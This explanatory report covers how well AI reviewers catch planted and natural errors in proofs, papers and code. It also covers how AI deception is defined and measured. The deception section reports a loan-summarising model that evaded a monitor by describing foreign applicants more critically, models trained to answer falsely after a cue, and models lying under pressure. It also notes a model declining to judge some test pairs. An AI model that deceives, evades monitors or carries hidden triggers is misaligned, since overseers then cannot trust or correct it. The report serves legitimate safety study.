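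Experts disagree even when they apply the same rule. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. In a study by Ospanov and colleagues, the two annotators gave the same mark to 58% of proofs and came within one point of each other on 85%. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators gave it the same label, and they discarded about 30% of solutions. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but removes the drafts that experts found hardest to judge. A reviewer will probably do worse on unfiltered drafts.

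### Lying, misleading and leaving things out

None of these rules cover why the flaw is there, a question that usually starts with philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. One way to do this is to lie, which means telling someone something you believe is false and intending them to believe it.

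By this definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is elsewhere, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner's lie is true. Someone who says something false but believes it to be true makes a mistake rather than tells a lie. Many philosophers would say that this person misleads others without deceiving them.

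People can also deceive without lying. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. A draft can work the same way:

> Each leg is 60 km long, so the car covers half the distance at each speed. The average of 30 and 60 is 45.

Every statement in this draft is true, so a reviewer looking for the first false one will find none, yet a hurried reader will conclude that the average speed is 45 km/h. Omissions can also deceive, although they aren't lies under the traditional definition. For example, a drafter might leave out the one case where a proof fails. A labelling rule that doesn't count omissions as errors may therefore label some deceptive drafts as sound.

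A draft is deceptive if its flaw is there to get a false conclusion or a bad argument accepted. It is still deceptive if the reviewer catches the flaw and isn't deceived, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

Some philosophers also drop the requirement that the deceiver believe the claim is false. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Under this broader definition, he has deceived her because he caused a false belief that he did not hold himself. This case may matter for language models, since a drafter might write whatever sounds convincing without any view about whether it is true.

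### Definitions made for AI

A model's intentions are hard to establish, so some definitions of deception leave them out. Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception in *AI Deception* (2023) as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), draws on research into animal signaling and defines deception by false beliefs that benefit the system. A single honest mistake meets neither definition.

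Other researchers keep intention but define it through behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward had developed with other colleagues. One agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

- The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision.
- The second agent has a false belief about the claim.
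- The first agent does not believe the claim.

They illustrate this with a small game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. Its opponent can't see which, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

The opponent attacks whenever the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 1 point if it retreats and 2 if it defends, so it defends. The opponent then acts as if the signaller were strong, but would act differently if it could see the truth, which in this framework means it has a false belief. The signaller does not believe that it is strong. It also intends to prevent the attack, because the signaller would retreat and get 3 points if the opponent were certain not to attack. The signaller therefore meets all three conditions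 for deception.

A similar test for a drafter would be to tell it that the reviewer is guaranteed to accept whatever it writes. If the drafter then gives the correct derivation or admits the gap, the flawed step was probably there to win acceptance. The test requires access to the drafter, because the draft alone can't show what the drafter would have written with acceptance guaranteed.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It gives a model a reason to say something false, then asks about the same fact several times without that pressure to establish what the model believes. The model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. If the correct answer is 40 km/h, a drafter that consistently answers 40 when asked plainly but writes 45 under pressure is accurate but dishonest, while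 one that answers 45 in both situations is inaccurate but honest.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest under pressure. So a drafter that makes fewer mistakes won't necessarily write fewer deceptive drafts.

MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, not omissions. It also builds the motive to mislead into its scenarios instead of checking for it in each response. A test like this, which compares statements about a single fact, could miss a dishonest argument for a true conclusion. Suppose a drafter simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s and knows that the method is invalid. It believes its answer, so a comparison of answers would find no lie. A researcher would have to ask the drafter whether cancelling the 6s is valid.

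### What the text can't show

All these definitions depend on facts about the drafter, such as what it believes, what its training rewarded, or what it would have done in another situation, but the reviewer usually has only the draft. The draft that averages 30 and 60 to get 45 km/h could be a small model's mistake, but a model that had already worked out the correct answer, 40, could write the same words to get 45 accepted. The reviewer can find the error in both cases, but it can't tell from the draft alone whether the error was deliberate. A high detection rate on deceptive drafts therefore shows that a reviewer can find their flaws, not that it can recognise deception.

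Researchers who can study the drafter have more evidence, but they also struggle to establish its motive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. They borrow a distinction from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Only the poker player's deception is strategic, but the dog's behaviour can look similar from outside.

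Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or acquired a habit of writing that way. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely but say that finding out would take further investigation.

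We also can't be sure what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They suggest that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, an answer that contradicts an earlier one might be sincere. Intent can also be unclear when a model role-plays. Given a MASK scenario about a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, Gemini wrote stage directions for its character, as if it were writing fiction, so it may not have been trying to fool anyone.

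*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) collected cases where a model's answer under pressure contradicted its earlier answer. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information about how each arose, about 25% of the labels changed. Some of the models' changed answers were probably random variation. In other cases, a model picked a wrong option because it was marked with a star and then gave a different reason. That could be a lie about its reasoning, but the model may have had no access to the real cause and made up a plausible one.

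The best evidence of deception is a plan to mislead in the model's private reasoning. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had a monitor read this reasoning along with the answer. The monitor labelled a response deceptive only if there was evidence of an attempt to mislead, so ordinary errors and unclear cases counted as not deceptive. Smith and colleagues point out that relying on such evidence means that deception a model never puts into words is labelled harmless.

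Asad and colleagues also asked models how likely their own answers were to be true. Models often gave their deceptive answers a low probability, which is a useful warning sign. But some models trained to answer falsely after a particular cue, such as an informal greeting, gave the false answers a high probability. So a model's own rating can't settle whether its draft is deceptive, either.

### What experiments use instead

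Because clear cases are so scarce, experiments on deceptive drafts use stand-ins.

| Source of the flaw | What is known about the drafter's aim | What a catch shows |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by others | The original drafter had no part in the flaw. The aim belongs to the experimenters, who wanted a flaw of a certain kind. | The reviewer can find that kind of flaw in that kind of draft. |
| Written under instruction to mislead | The drafter was following instructions. It may or may not have known that the claim was false. | The reviewer can resist the arguments this drafter writes on request. |
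| Rewarded for being wrong and convincing | Training favoured flaws that got accepted. Whether the drafter plans or believes anything is uncertain. | The reviewer can resist what this training produced, which may be fitted to a different judge. |
| Arising unprompted | Nobody asked for deception. Researchers infer the aim from private reasoning, answers elsewhere or changes in behaviour. | The reviewer found a flaw in a realistic case, if the label is right. |

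The wording of an instruction can change what the second kind of experiment measures. Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, had models write more than 10,000 explanations defending wrong verdicts on multiple-choice answers. When the answer was wrong, the prompt told the model that someone had already proved it correct and that it didn't need to check. If the model believed this, the researchers had misled it and it was not lying. Asad and colleagues asked outright for factually incorrect answers. Explanations from both experiments can test whether a reviewer resists a bad argument, but only those from Asad and colleagues give much reason to think the drafter knew the argument was bad.

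Asad and colleagues use "emergent deception" for unprompted cases, where the instructions did not ask for a false answer. But many of those scenarios put the model under pressure or gave it conflicting incentives, so they are little help in estimating how often a model would deceive someone in ordinary work.

### Why motive still matters

A drafter's motive affects which flaws turn up, so measuring how often a reviewer catches flaws of any origin isn't enough, even if the reviewer can't see the motive. Honest mistakes happen where the drafter is weak. In Zheng and colleagues' data, for example, a large share of first errors came within the first few steps. A deceptive drafter can put the flaw wherever the reviewer is weak, such as in a late step or an omission that the reviewer is instructed to ignore.

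Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of arithmetic slips but only 60% of omitted cases. If 90% of a drafter's honest mistakes are slips and 10% are omitted cases, the reviewer catches 91.5% of them. A deceptive drafter that knows this can omit a case every time, which lowers the detection rate to 60%. The rate falls even though the reviewer is just as good at catching each kind of flaw and the test included both.

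A draft can mislead its reviewer even if the drafter doesn't intend it to. If somebody generates a hundred wrong derivations and submits only those that a reviewer passes, the remaining flaws will be ones the reviewer tends to miss. Intention matters more when people improve the reviewer. A drafter with a trained habit will keep making the same kind of flaw until somebody retrains it, but one that reasons about its reviewer can move the flaw somewhere else.

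## How many planted errors do reviewers catch?

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need drafts whose errors they already know, and the simplest way to get them is to plant errors in sound work. In tests from 2025 and 2026, reviewers caught between 1% and 81% of planted errors. Much of that range comes from differences in how obvious the errors were, what the reviewer was looking for and what counted as a catch, so scores from different tests can't be ranked against each other. Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own. All the reviewers in these tests are older than the strongest models available in December 2026. The newest reviewers are Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, and several tests used models from 2025 or earlier.

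### Marking damaged proofs

Ospanov and colleagues built a test called Trojan-Bench by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed solutions. The most common errors were logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18). Reviewers marked each solution from 0 to 7, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme and sometimes with neither.

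The result is therefore a measure of agreement with experts' marks, not a detection rate. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two graders' marks) / (average squared gap if their marks were paired at random)

Suppose an expert gives four proofs 1, 3, 5 and 7 marks, and a model gives them 3, 5, 7 and 7. The squared gaps are 4, 4, 4 and 0, which average 3. Comparing every expert mark with every model mark gives an average squared gap of 10, so kappa is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. A model that gave every proof 7 marks would get a kappa of 0. Because the gaps are squared, a mark off by three counts nine times as much as one off by one.

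Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. With the reference solution and marking scheme, no model's agreement with the experts reached 0.70, a threshold that Ospanov and colleagues took from guidance on automated scoring in education. Without that material, the best model reached only 0.53. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, agreed less with the experts when they had the material.

Most models marked too generously. Even with the marking scheme, GPT-5 gave about one mark too many on average and GPT-4o about three, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. A generous mark suggests that the model missed an error, but the model may instead have detected the error but deducted too few marks for it.

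Ospanov and colleagues also tested their own grading method, in which a model argues for each possible mark and then judges the arguments. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, still below the experts' level. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

### Finding errors in research papers

Reviewers of research papers have more text to search and usually no reference answer. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao et al., 2025) tested five models on 713 altered machine learning papers, each with a planted error that undermined one of the paper's claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted 448 of these errors and GPT-5 planted 265. Each model had first searched for its own errors, and the researchers discarded those it found, along with others that looked too easy. About 5% of GPT-5's original errors and 32% of Gemini's passed all the checks, so every error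 in the test had already gone undetected in at least one search.

The reviewers read each paper as a PDF and listed up to ten passages that might contain errors, most serious first. A planted error counted as caught if either a text comparison or another model matched it to one of these passages. The reviewer didn't have to explain the error correctly.

| Reviewer | Caught by first passage | Caught by first three | Caught by first ten | Median passages listed |
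|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5 beat Gemini by 2.4 points when only the first passage counted and by 19 points when all ten did. Part of its lead probably comes from listing about twice as many passages as Gemini. Xi and colleagues didn't test the reviewers on unaltered papers, so nobody knows how many of the extra passages were false alarms.

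Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested newer models on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. The models caught the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71 of 100, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. With only 100 errors, the Wilson interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 61% to 79%, even before accounting for the grouping of errors within papers. A model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only a few of its decisions.

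Litvak didn't measure false alarms either. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers, while Reviewer3 wrote 125. Systems that wrote more comments generally caught more errors. One exception was GPT-5.5 with its extra reasoning switched off, which wrote 704 comments but caught only 66 errors.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered more fields, from econometrics to genomics, and found that GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of planted errors when a single prompt asked for every issue in the paper. It caught 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, a system that checks a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims. The improvement was especially large for faulty reasoning, where detection rose from 36.8% to 68.4%. OpenAIReview comes from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, which appears to be the authors' own group. The 71.6% is close to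 Litvak's 71%, but the two tests used different errors and ran the model differently, so the match is not strong evidence of a general rate.

### What clean copies add

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did measure mistaken criticisms. The study used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the reviewing models' training data ended. Each reviewer read four versions of every paper, one clean and three with up to four planted errors each, 357 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in the machine learning papers. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general issues, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a result in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add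 up to more than 100.

Three models from different companies voted on whether a review had caught each error. On the astrophysics papers, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, caught the most errors, at 70.6%. It combines models from three companies with tools that check calculations and retrieve cited papers. GPT-5.5 caught 61.3% of the astrophysics errors with detailed instructions but 68.9% with a shorter version, which was not significantly lower than Skepthical's rate. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed instructions caught 81.1% and Skepthical caught 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

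Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of a reviewer's criticisms of clean papers that are clearly wrong. Unlike the false alarm rate, which counts drafts, it counts criticisms, so a reviewer could criticise every clean paper and still have a low rate if most of its criticisms were reasonable. Most systems had rates below 10%, and Skepthical's were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

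Those two figures call for some caution because Skepthical's mathematics module judged the mathematical criticisms from every system. These criticisms accounted for half of all the false positives, so if Skepthical and its module make the same mistakes, Skepthical's rate could look better than it is. The researchers compared the automatic decisions about catches with a person's on only one paper, and they made no such comparison for false positives.

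### Asking for a review or asking for errors

Zubeldia and colleagues also tested how much the instructions matter, using a short prompt (one sentence asking for a referee report) and a detailed prompt (978 lines on how to find and check particular kinds of error). Claude Code used the same Opus 4.7 model as one of the plain reviewers but could also run programs and download papers.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
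|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

The detailed prompt more than doubled Claude Code's detection rate. With the short prompt, the agent only read the astrophysics papers and replied, although it could have run code. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers' claims. GPT-5.5's astrophysics score barely changed, so asking for a general review doesn't always understate what a model can find.

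Besides increasing catches, the detailed prompt raised the false-positive rates of all three plain models on the machine learning papers, to between 11.5% and 22.7%. GPT-5.5's rate rose even though its wrong criticisms fell from 12 to 9, because its total criticisms fell by a larger proportion, from 131 to 69.

A serious flaw in a paper may barely change an ordinary review. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to make 391 unsound versions of 133 accepted AI papers, for example by making a conclusion claim more than the results supported. They also made 540 versions with harmless edits, such as a switch from American to British spelling. They then compared reviews of the original and altered papers by the number of comments related to soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score.

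None of the 12 review systems reacted significantly more to the damaging edits than to the harmless ones. To check that their measures worked, Dycke and Gurevych constructed reviews that mentioned the flaw and lowered the score, and all three measures detected the difference. But these reviews were paraphrases of existing ones, so they varied less than real reviews. The systems often raised quite different points after a harmless edit, and that variation could hide a small reaction to a flaw. The result is good evidence that the flaws had little average effect on the reviews, but some reviews may still have mentioned them.

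Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, directly counted mentions of the planted errors in reviews of 115 of the altered papers. Their system, also called ProReviewer, listed the planted error as a weakness in 27% of cases, and the best competing system did so in 21%. ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. A test based only on the final review would count such an error as missed.

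Neither study measured how well the strongest models catch planted errors. Dycke and Gurevych used older models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and ProReviewer is built on a small open model. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 caught more than 60% of planted errors when asked only for a referee report.

### Comparing two experiments

A reviewer can also find a flaw and then decide that it doesn't matter. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair described an experiment from a published machine learning paper. The other was a copy in which a language model had introduced a methodological flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The reviewer saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the sounder proposal both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

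Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 declined to judge 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% overall if the refusals count as errors. The order of the proposals had a large effect on some models. Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single comparisons but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes all three models.

When models chose the flawed proposal, they had often noticed the relevant change but defended it as standard practice, or treated the flawed version's extra detail as a sign of rigour. On a harder set of 896 pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt said that one design contained a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. Many of their mistakes were therefore errors of judgement that a more specific prompt could correct.

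Reviewers rarely have a sound copy to compare with the draft, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each proposal alone, from 0 to 100. Opus 5 scored the original higher than its flawed copy 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was still the best model, but every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it saw both proposals together.

Some of the apparent misses may be errors in the test. Validators with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from these checks that 86% of the test's flaws are valid. Of the checked pairs that three leading models all failed, 66% were valid, compared with 93% of those that at least two solved. In many of the disputed pairs, the validators agreed that the experiment had changed but not that it was clearly worse. The researchers also removed pairs that were too easy for a group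 of models, so the remaining test is harder than a random sample of such flaws.

### Which errors get past reviewers

In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, almost every system had a higher average detection rate for blatant errors than for subtle ones. The three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. The two small models trained specifically to review papers missed more than 95% of even the blatant ones.

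Citation errors were harder to catch than expected from their severity labels. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of them and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical has to retrieve the cited papers, while Claude Code could have done so but never did. On the machine learning papers, Claude Code and two of the plain models with detailed instructions caught 58% to 60% of citation errors, slightly more than Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned enough of the machine learning literature to recognise many false claims about it. If so, a high detection rate in a familiar field may not carry over to a less familiar one.

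All seven of the errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the favourable ones, so a careful reviewer would ask whether they did.

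Reviewers can sometimes spot a wrong number because it contradicts another number in the paper, but to notice a missing statement they often have to know what should have been there. Seven errors in one field are a small sample, but they fit the earlier results on moral reasoning and software designs, where reviewers also caught fewer omissions than visible mistakes. Detection rates from tests without deletions will therefore tend to overstate how well reviewers catch omissions.

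### Pooling reviewers

Combining several reviewers catches more errors than using the best one alone. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 errors. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised this to 93. Nguyen and colleagues raised the detection rate from 71.6% to 83.3% by pooling six models in OpenAIReview.

The gains come from differences between the reviewers. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, and the repeated runs caught no additional errors. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, caught only 57 errors by itself, but it caught more of the errors the best model missed than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5.

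Reviewers still miss many of the same errors. If the six models tested by Nguyen and colleagues missed errors independently, all six would miss 0.7% of errors (the product of their miss rates). In fact, all six missed 16.7%. Some errors are hard for all the models, so adding another similar reviewer helps much less than it would if misses were independent.

Pooling also combines the reviewers' false alarms. Suppose six reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound drafts, independently of one another. If one flag is enough to reject a draft, they will reject 47% of the sound ones. Requiring at least two flags would reduce this to 11% but would also miss every error that only one reviewer caught.

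Neither pooling result includes a false alarm rate, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain in practice. The 11 systems that Litvak lists wrote 3,641 comments on the ten papers, counting duplicates. Someone would have to read about 364 comments per paper to find, on average, nine of its ten planted errors.

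## Do planted errors stand in for the errors models make on their own?

Software testers faced this question long before AI reviewers existed. In the 1970s, Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed error seeding, a way to estimate how many bugs a program still contains. Someone plants bugs in the program, and testers who don't know where they are look for bugs of any kind. The share of planted bugs they find serves as an estimate of the share of natural bugs they find.

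Suppose testers find 71 of 100 planted bugs, the same share that GPT-5.5 caught in Litvak's psychology papers, along with 20 bugs that nobody planted. If they find natural bugs at the same rate, the program started with about 28 of them (20/0.71), and about eight remain. But if natural bugs are half as easy to find, the testers caught only 35.5% of them. The program then started with about 56 (20/0.355), and about 36 remain. In general,

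natural errors ≈ natural errors found / (r × detection rate for planted errors)

where r is the detection rate for natural errors divided by the rate for planted ones. Error seeding assumes that r is 1. The counts of 71 and 20 fit either story, so the test itself can't reveal r.

Treating a reviewer's score on planted errors as the share of a model's own errors the reviewer would catch relies on the same assumption. In most experiments that allow a comparison, r looks well below 1, but the experiment with the most carefully planted errors suggests the opposite.

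### Early experiments with both kinds

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues used both natural and deliberate flaws. They asked people to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. A model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, some honestly and some with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. For half of the reviews, the person also saw eight criticisms written by the model.

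People found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries on their own and in 78% with the model's help. These aren't detection rates, because nobody knew how many flaws the summaries contained, and some of the extra criticisms may have been wrong. Detection could be measured only for the misleading summaries, because their writers had recorded the flaws they put in, which is the usual reason for planting errors. People found those flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help.

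McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. One test set contained bugs that paid programmers had planted in ChatGPT's code, and the other contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which people had noticed while rating its answers.

The planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch, partly by design. The researchers asked the programmers to check that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts, although they did not strictly enforce this. Somebody had already caught every one of the natural bugs, which selected for easier ones. Planted errors can therefore be harder to find than the natural errors in a test set, so a planted-error score isn't always too optimistic. But because of how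 the bugs were selected, the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT's bugs are generally easier to find than planted ones.

A planted bug might also be detectable from signs of editing, such as a line that doesn't match the style of the surrounding code. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, which makes obvious signs of editing unlikely. Larger ones did steadily better, but they could have noticed either the bug itself or subtler signs of editing. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time, so they were not just picking up whatever the classifier had learned.

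Training on planted bugs improved one version of CriticGPT more on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it learned not to report many types of error that the programmers rarely planted. People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, but 63% of the time for natural ones. Part of that difference is probably because the natural bugs were easier for the human critics.

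### The same checker on planted and real mistakes

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), Venkat and Anjali audited a commercial system that answers questions about databases. GPT-5.1 writes queries in SQL, a language for retrieving data, and explains the results in words. A confidence score then decides whether the user sees the answer, sees it with a warning or doesn't see it at all. The score combines three things:

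- fixed rules, such as a check that the tables named in a query exist
- the opinion of GPT-5 mini, which looks for problems such as unsupported claims
- the amount of agreement among five separate attempts at the question

Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. When an error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer to fit the new results, so the text and the data still agreed. Fixed rules covered four kinds, and all 240 of those answers were withheld on the basis of their scores. Catching the other four kinds depended on GPT-5 mini's judgement.

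| Planted error | Withheld after planting | Already withheld before planting | Newly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year or date | 90% | 42% | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum instead of an average | 75% | 38% | 26 of 37 |
| Reversed order or comparison | 75% | 33% | 29 of 40 |
| Part of the answer missing | 70% | 33% | 28 of 40 |

The score therefore withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with these planted errors, but only 43.7% of the 410 answers that GPT-5.1 got wrong on its own. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so it barely distinguished them from GPT-5.1's own errors.

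The 70% to 90% figure overstates how well the score detects planted errors, because it had already withheld a third or more of the same answers before the errors were planted. Subtracting the share of sound answers withheld gives a fairer comparison. Planting an error raised the share withheld by 37 to 48 percentage points. For real mistakes, the share withheld was eight points higher among wrong answers than among correct ones. The subtraction lowers both figures but leaves a large gap between them. On a second set of questions, the score withheld 54.8% of the wrong answers and 49.0% of the correct ones, a difference of less than six points.

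The labels are another weakness. GPT-5.4 labelled answers as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers, some of which were wrong. When Venkat and Anjali applied a rebuilt version of this labeller to the same answers, it changed 114 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. If many of the 410 "mistakes" were actually correct, letting them through was not an error. But the score's AUROC was 0.62 with the old labels and 0.63 with the new ones, so these label changes don't explain its poor performance. Two people who checked ten answers agreed with all the labels, but ten answers are too few to show whether the labels are accurate overall.

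The audit also provides little evidence about stronger reviewers, because GPT-5 mini was checking a larger model's work. The percentages are not GPT-5 mini's own detection rates. It objected to 58 of the 60 wrong calculations, for example, but the system still showed 11 of those 58 answers without a warning.

Venkat and Anjali illustrate why the real mistakes are so much harder to catch. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The model counts the rows whose location column names that state and gets 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. Nothing looks wrong, because the table exists, the rows are counted correctly and all five attempts may make the same choice. The planted errors, however, came from the list of failures that the checks were built to catch. Venkat and Anjali conclude that results on planted errors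 overstate how well the checks work on real ones.

*Beyond Imitation* reports a similar drop for research papers. Its review system caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On real papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it found the error in 16% of cases if the review had to match the withdrawal note exactly, and in 26% if a similar concern was enough.

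Some of this drop comes from differences between the tests. The planted errors were in AI conference papers, while most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. Some withdrawal notes were also vague. One identified the error only as a flaw in Lemma 9, and the matcher gave no credit to a review that had questioned whether Lemma 9 was correct. The withdrawn papers' authors had missed the errors before publication, so those errors were probably harder to find than the average mistake in a draft.

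### When the planted errors match the natural ones

Planting the kinds of error that models actually make would be an improvement, but even a close match may not be enough, as Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They studied self-correction, not review by a stronger model, and trained three small models to notice and fix planted errors in step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplication and 4×4 sudoku problems.

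Wu and colleagues studied the mistakes models tend to make in multiplication, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and wrote a program to plant similar ones. To test the imitation, they collected 100 faulty solutions from a version of each model trained only on correct work, and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the point where each solution first went wrong. For Google's gemma-3, the program exactly reproduced 99 of the 100 natural errors at least once.

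The test of error recognition was to cut a solution off just after its first error and check whether the model's next line acknowledged a mistake.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Qwen2.5 on multiplication was the only case without a drastic fall. Even there, the share of errors the model fixed fell from 99% to 40%, and it often repeated the original mistake.

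Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. Their program planted errors at random places, mostly in steps the model would have got right. A natural error occurs where the wrong step fits the model's own reasoning. In the car problem, a model that divides total distance by total time will probably detect the error if someone changes its answer from 40 km/h to 45, but a model that averages the two speeds will produce 45 itself and won't flag it.

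This explanation matters most when the drafter and the reviewer share a blind spot, as two copies of one model would. A stronger reviewer might not find the same wrong step plausible, and then its detection rate should fall less. Wu and colleagues' models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and reviewed work much like their own, so we can infer little from the size of the drop about how a much stronger reviewer would do.

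### Defective planted errors

Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. When Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 of the errors they had planted in research papers, they judged 33 to be valid, five to be ambiguous and two not to be errors. A good reviewer should not flag those last two, but the test would count both as misses.

Invalid planted errors can make a reviewer look worse than it is. Nguyen and colleagues' best single-model system caught 71.6% of the planted errors. If only 82.5% of the errors in the whole test were valid, as in the audit, and the system caught only valid ones, then it caught about 87% of the valid errors (71.6/82.5). That figure is an upper bound, because the system may also have flagged some of the invalid errors.

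Other defects make a test too easy. *Beyond Imitation* had people rate 50 planted contradictions. They found that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A reviewer might notice such a passage without following the paper's argument. When Wu and colleagues asked language models to plant errors, the models often stated in the text that they were making a mistake, or made mistakes that looked unnatural.

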